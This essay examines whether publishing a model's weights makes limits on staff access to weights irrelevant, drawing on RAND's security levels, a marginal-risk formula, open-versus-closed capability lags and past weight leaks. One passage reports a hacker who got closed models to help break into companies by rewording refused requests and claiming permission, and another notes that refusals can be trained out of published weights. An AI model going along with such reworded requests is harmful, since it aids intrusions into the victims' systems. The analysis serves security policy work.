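# Whether open-weight release makes insider weight-access controls irrelevant

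## Model weights, open release and controls on staff access

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, have put the weights of large models online for anyone to download. Security researchers advise AI companies to closely limit which staff can read, copy or change weights. Limits on copying do little to protect weights that anyone can download, so whether the advice still applies to a company that releases its weights depends on exactly what it publishes and what the limits are for.

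### From first training to a finished model

A language model turns text into more text through a very long series of calculations, and its weights are the numbers in those calculations. Training on many examples sets their values, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, explains in the background section of its report on open models. The weights are stored in one or more files. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models whose final weights range from 2.2 gigabytes, for a model meant for phones, to 758 gigabytes for the largest.

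Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), is based on this difference and cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only chips to run the model on and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. Running the model is estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

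Training proceeds in stages, each starting from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from the stage before. For its largest model, the K2 Team began with pre-training, which trained the model to predict the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. This took most of the computing power. The team then continued the same training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents. Next came post-training, which makes a model follow instructions, reason, use tools and refuse harmful requests. The team trained five separate copies by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behaviour that earns a good score. Each copy specialised in a different area, such as search or scientific reasoning. The team merged the five by combining their weights, which took a few minutes, and finished with a round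 of training on worked demonstrations. Post-training lasted about 13 days.

People use "a model" to mean one set of weights out of many. The K2 Team, for example, published 68 checkpoints of its largest model and 380 across all six models.

Some model versions serve only internal purposes. Developers train helpful-only versions to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones, so that testers can measure what the model can do without refusals. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Helpful-only snapshots of it existed alongside the standard model during training, and Anthropic used one in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology protocols.

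### What a developer hands over when it publishes weights

Open-weight release means publishing a model's weights for download, usually without the training data or the full training code. People who download the weights can train the model further for their own purposes, including to remove its safeguards. They can run it on their own or rented machines without sending any data to the developer. The developer cannot see what they do with the weights or take the weights back. NTIA mentions that the French company Mistral AI released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it.

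Outsiders can use a closed model only by sending text to the developer's servers and getting text back, and the developer can monitor their use, refuse requests or cut off their access. Access can also fall between closed and open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, with "downloadable" and "fully open" as separate levels at the open end.

People often blur those last two when they talk about "open source" AI. Open source in the full sense means that outsiders also get enough of the code and data, or of the information about them, to attempt the training themselves. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, sorted 41 releases and found 27 that offered weights with little else and 14 that were open in the fuller sense. The study drew largely on models with technical reports, so its sample probably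 makes the field look more open than it is. The K2-Horizon models would belong with the 14. Their weights came with 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories, and the K2 Team says that other developers of open-weight models rarely release the data or the intermediate checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, could follow the change step by step in the OLMo and Apertus models, which are exceptions because their developers had released a checkpoint after each stage.

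Using a published model also requires the hardware to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, even at reduced precision, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of the servers. Renting hardware costs less at first, and small models run on a personal computer. Still, although anyone can download the weights of the largest open models, only people with access to a good deal of hardware, such as staff at an AI company, can readily use them.

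Companies that release open weights don't necessarily release everything they own. NTIA points out that a developer can publish a base model, meaning one that has only been pre-trained, and keep the consumer product it builds on that model closed.

### Why so many staff can reach the weights

An insider is an employee, contractor or partner whose work gives them access to the developer's systems. At a large developer, many insiders work closely with the weights. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the many teams needed for data collection, pre-training and post-training, which results in "many people with access to the model weights".

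The first remedy Shah and colleagues propose is least privilege, which means each person gets only the access their job requires, and only for as long as they need it. A dedicated team monitors who has access and how they use it. Shah and colleagues also want fewer people to be able to reach the weights on their own authority, which requires software interfaces that let engineers do their normal work without having a copy of the file.

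Restricting staff access to weights is difficult because, as RAND observed, popular software for debugging and for studying what goes on inside a model gives its user the full weights. Some of the experts RAND consulted held that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number of people who can access them to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

This explanation does not depend on what happens to the model afterwards. A company that plans to publish its weights needs the same teams to make them.

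### The main controls

Weight-access controls limit and record who can read, copy or change weights inside a developer. Much of the field's thinking about them goes back to RAND's report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Attackers had already used the great majority of these against real systems. One category covers bribery, extortion and placing agents as job candidates, but insiders can also use methods from many of the others, and the experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Later work relies heavily on the report. Shah and colleagues refer readers to it for details, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still cites it for its advice to have fewer authorised staff.

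The report sets out five security levels, according to the attacker that each should stop. Insiders come in only at the third, and most of the following controls belong to that level:

- Limits on who may read or write weights. Nobody gets plain read access to the file. Staff work through restricted interfaces, or with a cap on how much data they can take out, or on a machine with no network connection. RAND would allow at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights under a cap, 50 to use the isolated machines and 20 to make copies.
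- A register of copies. The company keeps weights in a small number of central places and tracks every copy on its network.
- Approval by more than one person. Copying the full weights needs the consent of several people, including a senior executive, and any change to sensitive code needs two.
- Alerts on copying. Automatic monitoring picks out sudden increases in outgoing data, unusually long connections and similar anomalies.
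- Usage logging, which means recording what staff ask a model to do and on which machines. Delaney and colleagues ask companies to report whether they log all interactions with internal models, and how many people can use versions with reduced safety filters.

RAND suggests capping output at one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. Even if an engineer used the whole cap to smuggle out the largest K2-Horizon model, it would take 63 years, or almost 16 for a rougher copy that keeps four bits of each weight instead of sixteen. But the K2 Team has published this model, so the engineer could download it instead.

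The controls have known gaps, even at companies that do not release their weights. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a risk analysis of a laboratory with bandwidth limits on staff devices, multi-party access and anomaly detection. The laboratory's security is designed to resist unsophisticated insiders but does not account for sophisticated ones. Anthropic said much the same of its own defences in a February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote.

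### Three harms, and the question they raise

Delaney and colleagues distinguish three things a hostile insider might do with a company's internal models: take copies outside the company, alter the models or misuse them. Publishing a model's weights affects each of these threats differently.

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read or copy the weights. Unauthorized copying breaches it and lets the thief, or whoever receives the copy, run the model without the developer's safeguards. Publishing the weights removes this harm, but only for the exact checkpoint published and only from the day of publication. RAND accepts in its report that once a model is public, "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it".

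Alteration is a breach of integrity, which means keeping weights, and the data and code that produce them, safe from unauthorised change. An insider might poison the training data, for instance, or corrupt the code that runs the training. Publication cannot remove this harm, since everyone who downloads the weights then gets the altered version. RAND put integrity outside the scope of its report, so the threat list on which the field relies is a list of ways to steal. (It does mention that one of its measures, the regular comparison of software in use with a protected master copy, could serve integrity too.)

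A staff member can misuse a model without stealing or tampering with it, by having it help with something forbidden, such as a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon. Publishing the weights could remove the added risk from insiders only to the extent that the public version is as capable and unrestricted as the internal one and outsiders have the computing power to run it.

A single control often protects against more than one of these harms. For example, requiring two people to approve each sensitive step prevents a lone engineer from copying the weights or secretly changing the code that handles them. Publishing the weights can therefore remove one reason for a control without making the control any less necessary.

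When a developer publishes the weights of some of its models, which of its weight-access controls still prevent harm that publication has not already made possible? What the law requires of the developer is a separate matter. People treat two different claims as a short answer. The first concerns a single model and is hard to dispute. Once a developer has published a checkpoint, stopping staff from copying that checkpoint achieves nothing.

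The other claim is that a developer that publishes some of its models has little reason to restrict its staff's access to any weights. This covers all the weights on the company's servers, including those still in training and those it will never release, and it covers alteration and improper use as well as copying. It follows from the more modest claim about a single model only if the company has published everything its controls protect, and if copying is all they protect against. The K2 Team, with its 380 public checkpoints, comes unusually close to meeting the first condition, while a company that publishes only the final weights of its latest model is far from meeting it. Publishing more would not help either developer meet the second condition.

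## The argument that publishing weights removes the reason to guard them

Written out in steps, the case for the broader claim goes like this:

1. Weight-access controls exist to stop people from copying weights.
2. Anyone can copy weights that a developer has published.
3. So stopping staff from copying those weights prevents nothing.
4. Controls cost money and slow research.
5. So a developer that publishes weights has little reason to keep its controls.

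Nobody seems to have defended this whole argument in print as a claim about a publisher's own staff, but several writers have defended parts of it or similar conclusions.

### Who comes close to making the argument

Muffett comes closest to this argument in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, a security specialist's reply to RAND's report. He might apply RAND's advice, which includes insider-threat programmes, to a company's HR database, but for the weights of leading models he calls it "utterly useless in the real world". He argues from the history of Unix, an operating system whose source code AT&T shared with universities under severe legal restrictions. People at the universities largely ignored the restrictions and passed copies around for some twenty years. Around 1995, the free system Linux became a credible replacement, and most of the companies that sold proprietary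 versions of Unix eventually lost their market.

In Muffett's example, the secret still had some value after years of leaks and became worthless only once a free substitute was good enough. The example is therefore much more relevant to what other developers release than to whether a company that has published one model should let its staff copy the next. It is also about business, while RAND wants companies to guard weights partly because thieves might misuse them. A company could profit from openness and still cause harm by losing a dangerous model.

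The premise that guarding weights hinders research has better support. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage accepts that limiting access to weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute, and that dividing up information leaves fewer people looking at each research problem. No company could accept a measure that halved the speed of its research or drove its researchers to a competitor, but he thinks most measures would do far less harm. He still concludes that weights are worth protecting. He argues that almost nobody who uses a model, including most researchers at AI companies, needs direct access to its weights. A well-designed interface could let them query a model and train it further without letting them copy the weights. For now, restricting access hinders research more than this suggests, because popular tools for debugging and studying models require access to the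 full weights, as RAND found. Brundage expects research and shared software to reduce this problem.

### What publication does make pointless

The argument is right for a file that has already been published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An employee who makes an unauthorised copy adds one more to those millions. Caps on outgoing data, a register of copies and approval by several people therefore do nothing to protect that file, however well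 they work.

Logging what staff do with a published model isn't much better. An employee who wants to use it without leaving a record can download it and run it at home. The cost of hardware is an obstacle for the largest models, though Muffett mentions enthusiasts who run 671-billion-parameter models on $1,500 PCs (presumably very slowly). The logs will mostly catch people who are careless or need the company's machines.

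A developer can therefore drop its restrictions on reading and copying for every checkpoint it has published.

### Where the argument fails

The first premise leaves out tampering by staff, which some of the same controls guard against. The conclusion doesn't follow even if copying is the only concern, because the argument first uses "weights" to mean a particular file and then to mean everything on the company's servers. A valid conclusion would be that a developer has little reason to stop staff from copying the files it has published.

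Ending the protection of published weights would do little to reduce the developer's security burden. Most of that burden probably comes from restricted interfaces, monitoring and delays to people's work, and most of these remain as long as the company has any weights to protect. Brundage makes a related point when he separates the question "whether some weights aren't worth protecting" from whether to develop ways of protecting the others.

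### How much a control is worth

Whether a developer publishes weights is too coarse a test. What matters is how much harm a control prevents that people could not do anyway with public models. NTIA used this kind of comparison, known as marginal risk, to assess open models. It counted only the risks that open models add to those of closed models and other technology, and that future open models add to those of models already released. Applied to a control on copying, the same reasoning gives a simple formula:

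value of a control = reduction in yearly leak probability × exposure period in years × (harm from a leak − harm already possible with the best public substitute)

The exposure period runs from when a set of weights is created until it is published or deleted. A leak during this period gives away weights that are not yet public. The best public substitute is the most capable model whose weights anyone can download at the time.

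Suppose an insider at a hypothetical developer has a 4% chance per year of leaking a given set of weights, and a certain control reduces that to 1%. A leak would enable 100 units of harm, but people could already do 30 of those with the best public substitute, so the leak would add 70. If the developer keeps the model private for a year, the control prevents an expected 0.03 × 1 × 70, or 2.1 units of harm. If it publishes the model after two months, the control prevents a sixth of that, or 0.35 units. After publication, the control has no further value for that model because its weights are already public.

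Suppose this developer has three equally dangerous models on its servers. One is already public, one is due for release in two months, and one will stay private for at least a year. Over the year, the control is worth 0 + 0.35 + 2.1, or 2.45 units. A developer that kept all three private would get 6.3 units from the same control. So publishing weakens the case for controls, by more than half in this example, but doesn't remove it. If a unit stands for $1 million, the control is worth having as long as it costs less than $2.45 million a year, including the cost of slower research.

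The formula is rough because it counts a leak on the last day before publication as just as harmful as one on the first, although the thief gains only a day. A stricter version would count the thief's head start. Suppose that the 70 units are the harm a thief could add with a full year's head start, and that this harm builds up evenly. A leak at a random moment gives an average head start of half the exposure period. The control is then worth 1.05 units for the model kept private for a year and only about 0.03 for the model due out in two months. On these assumptions, a developer that publishes its models soon after training them has a weak case for costly controls on copying. For dangerous models, the simple formula may be closer to the truth, because harm need not build up evenly. Someone who used a stolen model to look for security holes in widely used software might do most of the damage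 in the first few weeks.

Controls aimed at staff can prevent harm even at a company that cannot keep out spies, because an employee might publish weights that a foreign state would keep to itself. AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses AI companies' safety practices, holds that "achieving most of the benefits of security requires SL5", the highest of RAND's five levels, and that companies aren't really planning to get there. Staff controls may therefore seem to do little to reduce the chance of a leak, if a foreign intelligence service can take the weights whatever the company does. But Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short list of possible motives, considers it unlikely that a state would publish a model it had stolen, since the theft would harm the state's diplomatic relations if it became known. People with strong views about open source might publish one on principle. An employee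 who did so could give everyone a model that only one government had obtained before.

The harm possible with public models is also hard to determine, because the best public substitute keeps changing. OpenAI relied on a comparison with existing models in 2025 when deciding whether to publish gpt-oss. It trained gpt-oss to carry out malicious tasks, tested it, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this baseline is "a moving target". Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar capability without comparable tests. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous.

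NTIA warns against using the comparison this way, because the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. The warning applies less when the comparison is used to estimate the value of a control. Subtracting the harm that public models make possible leaves the harm that a control can still prevent, and doing so does not require judging whether the subtracted harm is acceptable.

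### The argument from other developers' releases

A bolder version of the argument applies even to companies that have never published a model. If open models from other developers are nearly as capable as a company's best closed model, a thief gains little by stealing the closed model, so the company has little reason to guard it.

Banerjee writes that a foreign government might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, but that if open models are only a couple of months behind, the best closed models "aren't that valuable on the margin". Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He is writing about government policy, such as export bans and compulsory safeguards, and does not discuss controls on staff, but if he is right, those controls lose much of their purpose.

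Uren's main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The hacker was not very skilled. Investigators learned his name because he edited his CV on the server he used to launch the attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and said he had permission. Uren believes the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on a user's own machine.

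The example weakens the case for guarding weights in two ways. Public models can already do much of what an ordinary criminal wants. And one of the main reasons to fear stolen weights is that a thief can remove the safeguards, but here the safeguards on the official services barely got in the way. An attack can also cost less with an open model. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Opus 4.5, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open but did less well.

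### How far open models lag behind closed ones

How much of this applies to the most capable models depends on how far open models lag behind them, and the measured lag varies with the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general capability index to find when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

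The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model. An average over a longer period is therefore more informative. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

Both figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of results on 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This may be because developers train open models, on purpose or by accident, on material that resembles the public tests. The longer lag would matter more to a thief who wants a model for real work.

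In cybersecurity, where the harm from a leak is easiest to picture, the gap between open and closed models is wider than the overall figure of three months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October 2026. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

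AISI's tests give a similar range. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been public for about a month, did about as well on three new simulated networks as a closed model Anthropic had released in June.

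In the formula, these lags limit the exposure period, because leaking a private model adds no further harm once an open model has caught up with it. Suppose, in the invented example, that the harm possible with public models stays at 30 until an open model catches up and then jumps to 100. If the developer keeps its model private for a year, a three-month lag cuts the value of the control from 2.1 units to about 0.5, and a lag of six and a half months, as in cybersecurity, cuts it to about 1.1. Other developers' open releases therefore do remove much of the value of guarding any one closed model.

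Banerjee and Uren's argument fails when it is extended from one model to the whole company, much as the original argument did. By the time an open model catches up, a leading developer has usually trained something better. If the company in the example produced a new best model every three months, each with the same advantage over public models, it would always have a model whose leak would add 70 units of harm. The control would be worth 2.1 units a year for as long as this continued, even though each model needed protection for only three months. The argument works better for a company that has stopped producing models ahead of the open ones.

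Raschka measures the lag from the day a closed model became publicly available, but notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Insiders may have access to those models, so the gap between what they could leak and what the public already has can be longer than any of the published figures.

### When a lead of some months is worth protecting

Some unreleased models have no lead over public ones to protect. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, then the strongest American open model. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) ranked it behind two Chinese open models from that summer, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. A leak a month before release would have given the world a model less capable overall than two it could already download. It would have added close to no harm beyond what was already possible, even though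 the exposure period wasn't over. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers uses a similar comparison in its exemption for models weaker than a public one.

A model that ranks lower overall can still be better at one dangerous task, so the comparison has to cover dangerous tasks specifically. The result also applies only to Muse Spark Open and not to Meta as a whole, which had announced a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, a few days before.

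A closed model's lead also matters little where public models can already do the damage. Lee (2026) gives an example in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. The makers of Firefox publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix can attack users in the meantime. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, produced working attacks from such fixes for six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Leaking a closed model that could do the same would add little to the risk those users already face.

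The case is different after a sudden improvement in closed models. AISI values the gap between closed and open models because it gives defenders of computer systems time to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good without safeguards. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. Claude Mythos 5 came out in June, and no open model matched it until November. If an employee had leaked its weights on the day of its release, attackers would have had that capability without safeguards about five months sooner.

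How much those months help depends on what defenders do with them. If nobody uses the lead to repair anything, it only postpones the harm. Defenders do seem to use the time, and they don't seem to have enough of it. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a flood of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", and emergency response teams under strain as more people and money went into fixing software. With so many repairs unfinished, a few extra months before attackers get a better model could prevent a good deal of damage. A few months would help much less in a field where defenders could do little in that time or would need years.

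Some people value the lead for its own sake. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, focuses on competition between the United States and China, which experts put seven to ten months behind. A single leak gives away a larger share of a small lead than of a large one. But a rival will also soon close a small lead without stealing anything, so the argument needs some reason to think that a few months would be decisive.

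Banerjee describes one exception to his general doubts about the value of stolen weights. He imagines a company that uses an unreleased model to do its own AI research five times as fast. A rival that stole the model could speed up its research by the same factor. The advantage from stealing an ordinary model lasts only until public models catch up, but this rival could use that time to build better models of its own and might still be ahead when public models matched the stolen one. The harm from such a leak grows with the length of the head start, so guarding the model matters most before its release.

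## Model versions that exist before release

Every published model is private first, if only for the days between the end of training and the upload. By release, its developer has usually produced many versions and publishes only one or two of them. So even a developer known for open models has weights to protect, some until release and others long after.

### What one release leaves behind

Training produces a series of checkpoints, and most developers publish only the last. (The K2 Team, unusually, published 68 for its largest model.) Developers may also keep the base model private, along with any specialised copies they merge into the final one. Some versions date from before safety training, and helpful-only versions were never trained to refuse. A careful developer may also train a few copies to be as dangerous as possible, to learn how dangerous a hostile user could make the model once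 its weights are public.

Meta released the first Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, and versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 followed by early September. In August, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers. Meta had made Glimmer by distillation, training it to learn from the larger, closed Muse Spark. Muse Spark Open followed in October. Meta's PyTorch team wrote in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that Muse Spark Open has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3. Anyone who downloads the open model therefore gets a close relative of a model whose weights Meta was still withholding.

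The effect of leaking an unreleased version depends on what people can already do with the published one. An early checkpoint is usually less capable than the finished model, so few people would want it for its abilities after the release. A version without safety training would appeal more to criminals. But anyone with the published weights can train the refusals away for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to make, so leaking the unrestricted version would do little more than save people some work.

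Copies that a developer has trained to be dangerous still need protection after the ordinary version is released, because they contain the results of specialist data, skilled work and computing time that someone downloading the ordinary version would have to supply themselves. They need this protection until the developer deletes them. Deleting a copy costs less than guarding it for years, but a developer may want to keep one, for example to repeat a test if someone questions the result.

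Before the release, a leak of any reasonably finished version does more harm, because outsiders have no published model to start from.

### The 71 days before Muse Spark Open

Meta first offered Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August 2026 as the model behind a new programming tool, described in *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent* (Campbell, 2026). Five days later, the company announced that it planned to publish the model's weights. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, called Muse Spark 1.2 Meta's most advanced model on the market at the time. Ars Technica reported in *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) that the weights would follow "in the next few weeks". On 2 September, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 as a service. Constantin reported that Meta still planned to publish the weights of 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of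 1.3. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October.

The new name left some doubt about what Meta had published. Because the model came out after 1.3, many observers suspected that it was a version of Meta's latest model that safety training had damaged. Lambert thought it was much more likely to be Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. That training would have lowered its score on a general capability index by only one point, and Meta had said in August that it was preparing to release 1.2. This was an inference, but the title of the PyTorch team's announcement supports it.

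The weights stayed private for 66 days after the promise. The exposure period began earlier, because Meta must have had finished weights by 5 August to offer the model. That period therefore lasted at least 71 days, plus the time Meta spent testing the model before launch.

Leaking Muse Spark 1.2 at the start of this period would have given the public the model ten weeks early, in a form that Meta did not consider ready for publication. When Meta runs a model as a service, it can add guardrails, such as filters on requests and answers, but people who download the weights can leave these out. Meta therefore gave the open version more safety training to make it, in the PyTorch team's words, "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". A leaked copy of 1.2 would have had neither the guardrails nor the extra training.

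This difference would have helped mainly people who use a model without modifying it, and they could have waited for someone else to post a retrained copy. Meta does not seem to have published the August version unaltered, so that version's exposure period technically has not ended, but a leak now would add very little to what Muse Spark Open already makes available.

A leak would also have cut short Meta's testing. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the company evaluated the model for the most severe risks and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. Meta published the detailed results with the weights and planned to publish a full evaluation report later. In August, outsiders could not know how the tests would turn out, and Meta may not have known either.

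A leaked copy would also have been useful to people without a data centre. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), but it runs on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. This is partly because of optimisation that Meta announced with the release, which the first people to get a leaked copy would have had to do themselves.

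The number of people who could have leaked Muse Spark Open probably grew as its release approached. On the first day, seven companies offered access to the model through their platforms, four sites offered the weights for download, and software was ready to run it on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. So many companies could hardly have prepared for this unless some of them received the weights in advance. Controls on Meta's staff do not cover a copy on a partner's machine, and past leaks of models before release suggest that such copies are a serious weakness.

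### Early leaks from developers that publish

The best-known case is LLaMA, a family of four Meta models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. Meta announced it in February 2023 and let researchers apply for the weights. *Runaway LLaMA*, a news article, reports that a user of the message board 4chan soon posted a link from which anyone could download the models. The leak presumably came from someone who had received the weights with Meta's approval, since Meta was sending out copies at the time. The leak made a restricted release public rather than bringing a scheduled one forward, because Meta had not announced a date for a general release.

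The consequences for Meta were mostly political. In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, given its "seemingly minimal protections", and that it appeared not to have assessed the risk properly. They noted that LLaMA, now in public hands, wrote a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money, while OpenAI's ChatGPT refused. The senators also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through an interface instead of sending them the weights. Security researchers now recommend much the same remedy for a developer's own staff.

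After the leak, Meta said it would continue its open research practices, as Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*. It published later Llama models itself.

Mistral, the French developer, had a similar experience. Around 28 January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old Mistral model. VentureBeat reported that Mensch did not demand its removal but commented on the page that the poster might consider giving credit.

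Mistral had built this model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 for a few selected customers. Its main training had ended about four months before the leak, on the day the company released its first open model, Mistral 7B. Even so, The Decoder reported that in early tests by users, the leaked model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, in most comparisons. The age of a private model is therefore a poor guide to what a leak would add to the models already public. This leak seems to have done Mistral no great harm, and nobody seems to have shown that it harmed anyone else.

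The evidence for the third case, Llama 3.1 405B, is much weaker. Epoch AI dates Meta's official release to 23 July 2024. That day, GenAI360's newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that the model had "allegedly" leaked the day before through Hugging Face and 4chan. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM* attributes the leak to a Hugging Face page whose owner apparently failed to make it private in time. The first account gives the download size as almost 820 gigabytes and the second as roughly 764. These figures match if the first is in decimal units and the second in binary, so the accounts probably describe the same files. However, both may rely on the same 4chan post, in which case their agreement proves little.

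If the accounts are right, the leak came about a day before release, so it mainly let people start a very long download early. A leak some months earlier might have mattered a good deal, because the model ranked second of the 67 that Epoch AI was tracking when it was released. The owner of the page may have worked for Meta or a partner, or may have had no connection with either.

No comparable leak from 2025 or 2026 seems to have been confirmed. In the two confirmed cases, a customer's employee leaked Mistral's model, and an outside recipient most likely leaked LLaMA. This is weak evidence that a developer about to release a model should worry at least as much about partners as about its own engineers, because two cases are very few and a leak posted on 4chan is easier to notice than one passed quietly to a competitor.

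Different controls might have helped in each case. Limits on copying inside Meta could not have stopped a researcher from passing on a file that Meta had sent him, but giving him access only through an interface might have. Mistral's watermark could help trace a copy to the customer who received it, which may discourage future leaks but does not recover the weights. If someone did simply forget to make a page private, the useful precaution would have been to require a second person's approval for the upload. This is one of the controls that companies can apply to their own staff with little extra work, since large uploads to public sites are rare.

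### Why a leak may not count as a theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the research by a large international group of experts, found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights by December 2025. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks may not count because "theft" usually suggests that someone took weights they had no permission to have, for example by breaking into a server. The LLaMA leak most likely began with someone who was allowed to have the file but not to share it, and so did the Mistral leak, judging by Mensch's account. If Llama 3.1 405B leaked because someone chose the wrong setting on a web page, that person may not have meant to release anything.

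A leak and a theft breach confidentiality equally, because either way the weights reach people who were not supposed to have them. But a company should respond to them differently, because stronger defences against hackers do not stop an authorised recipient from leaking the weights. An employee who copies unreleased weights from a company server falls between the two. He may have permission to work with the file but not to take it home, and whether this is a leak or a theft depends mostly on what he does next.

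The absence of confirmed thefts and the short list of leaks are weak evidence about how often weights get out. A company that discovers a theft has reasons to keep quiet about it, and a competent thief may go undetected. The record is most complete for weights that end up on public sites, which is also the outcome that gives the most people access to a dangerous model.

### The argument from choice

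A developer that intends to publish a model may test it, find it more dangerous than expected, and decide to keep it private or train it further before release. If somebody leaks the weights before testing is finished, the developer loses that choice. Even a company that has published every model so far therefore has a reason to guard the next one until it decides whether to release it.

A developer can keep a model private now and publish it later. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also release it in parts. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, it held back the setting that lets the model reason longest until it had finished additional safety tests (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). Someone with the weights could presumably have let the model reason for as long as they liked.

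On 11 July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would delay its open-weight model, due the following week, to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". This was the second delay that summer. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August.

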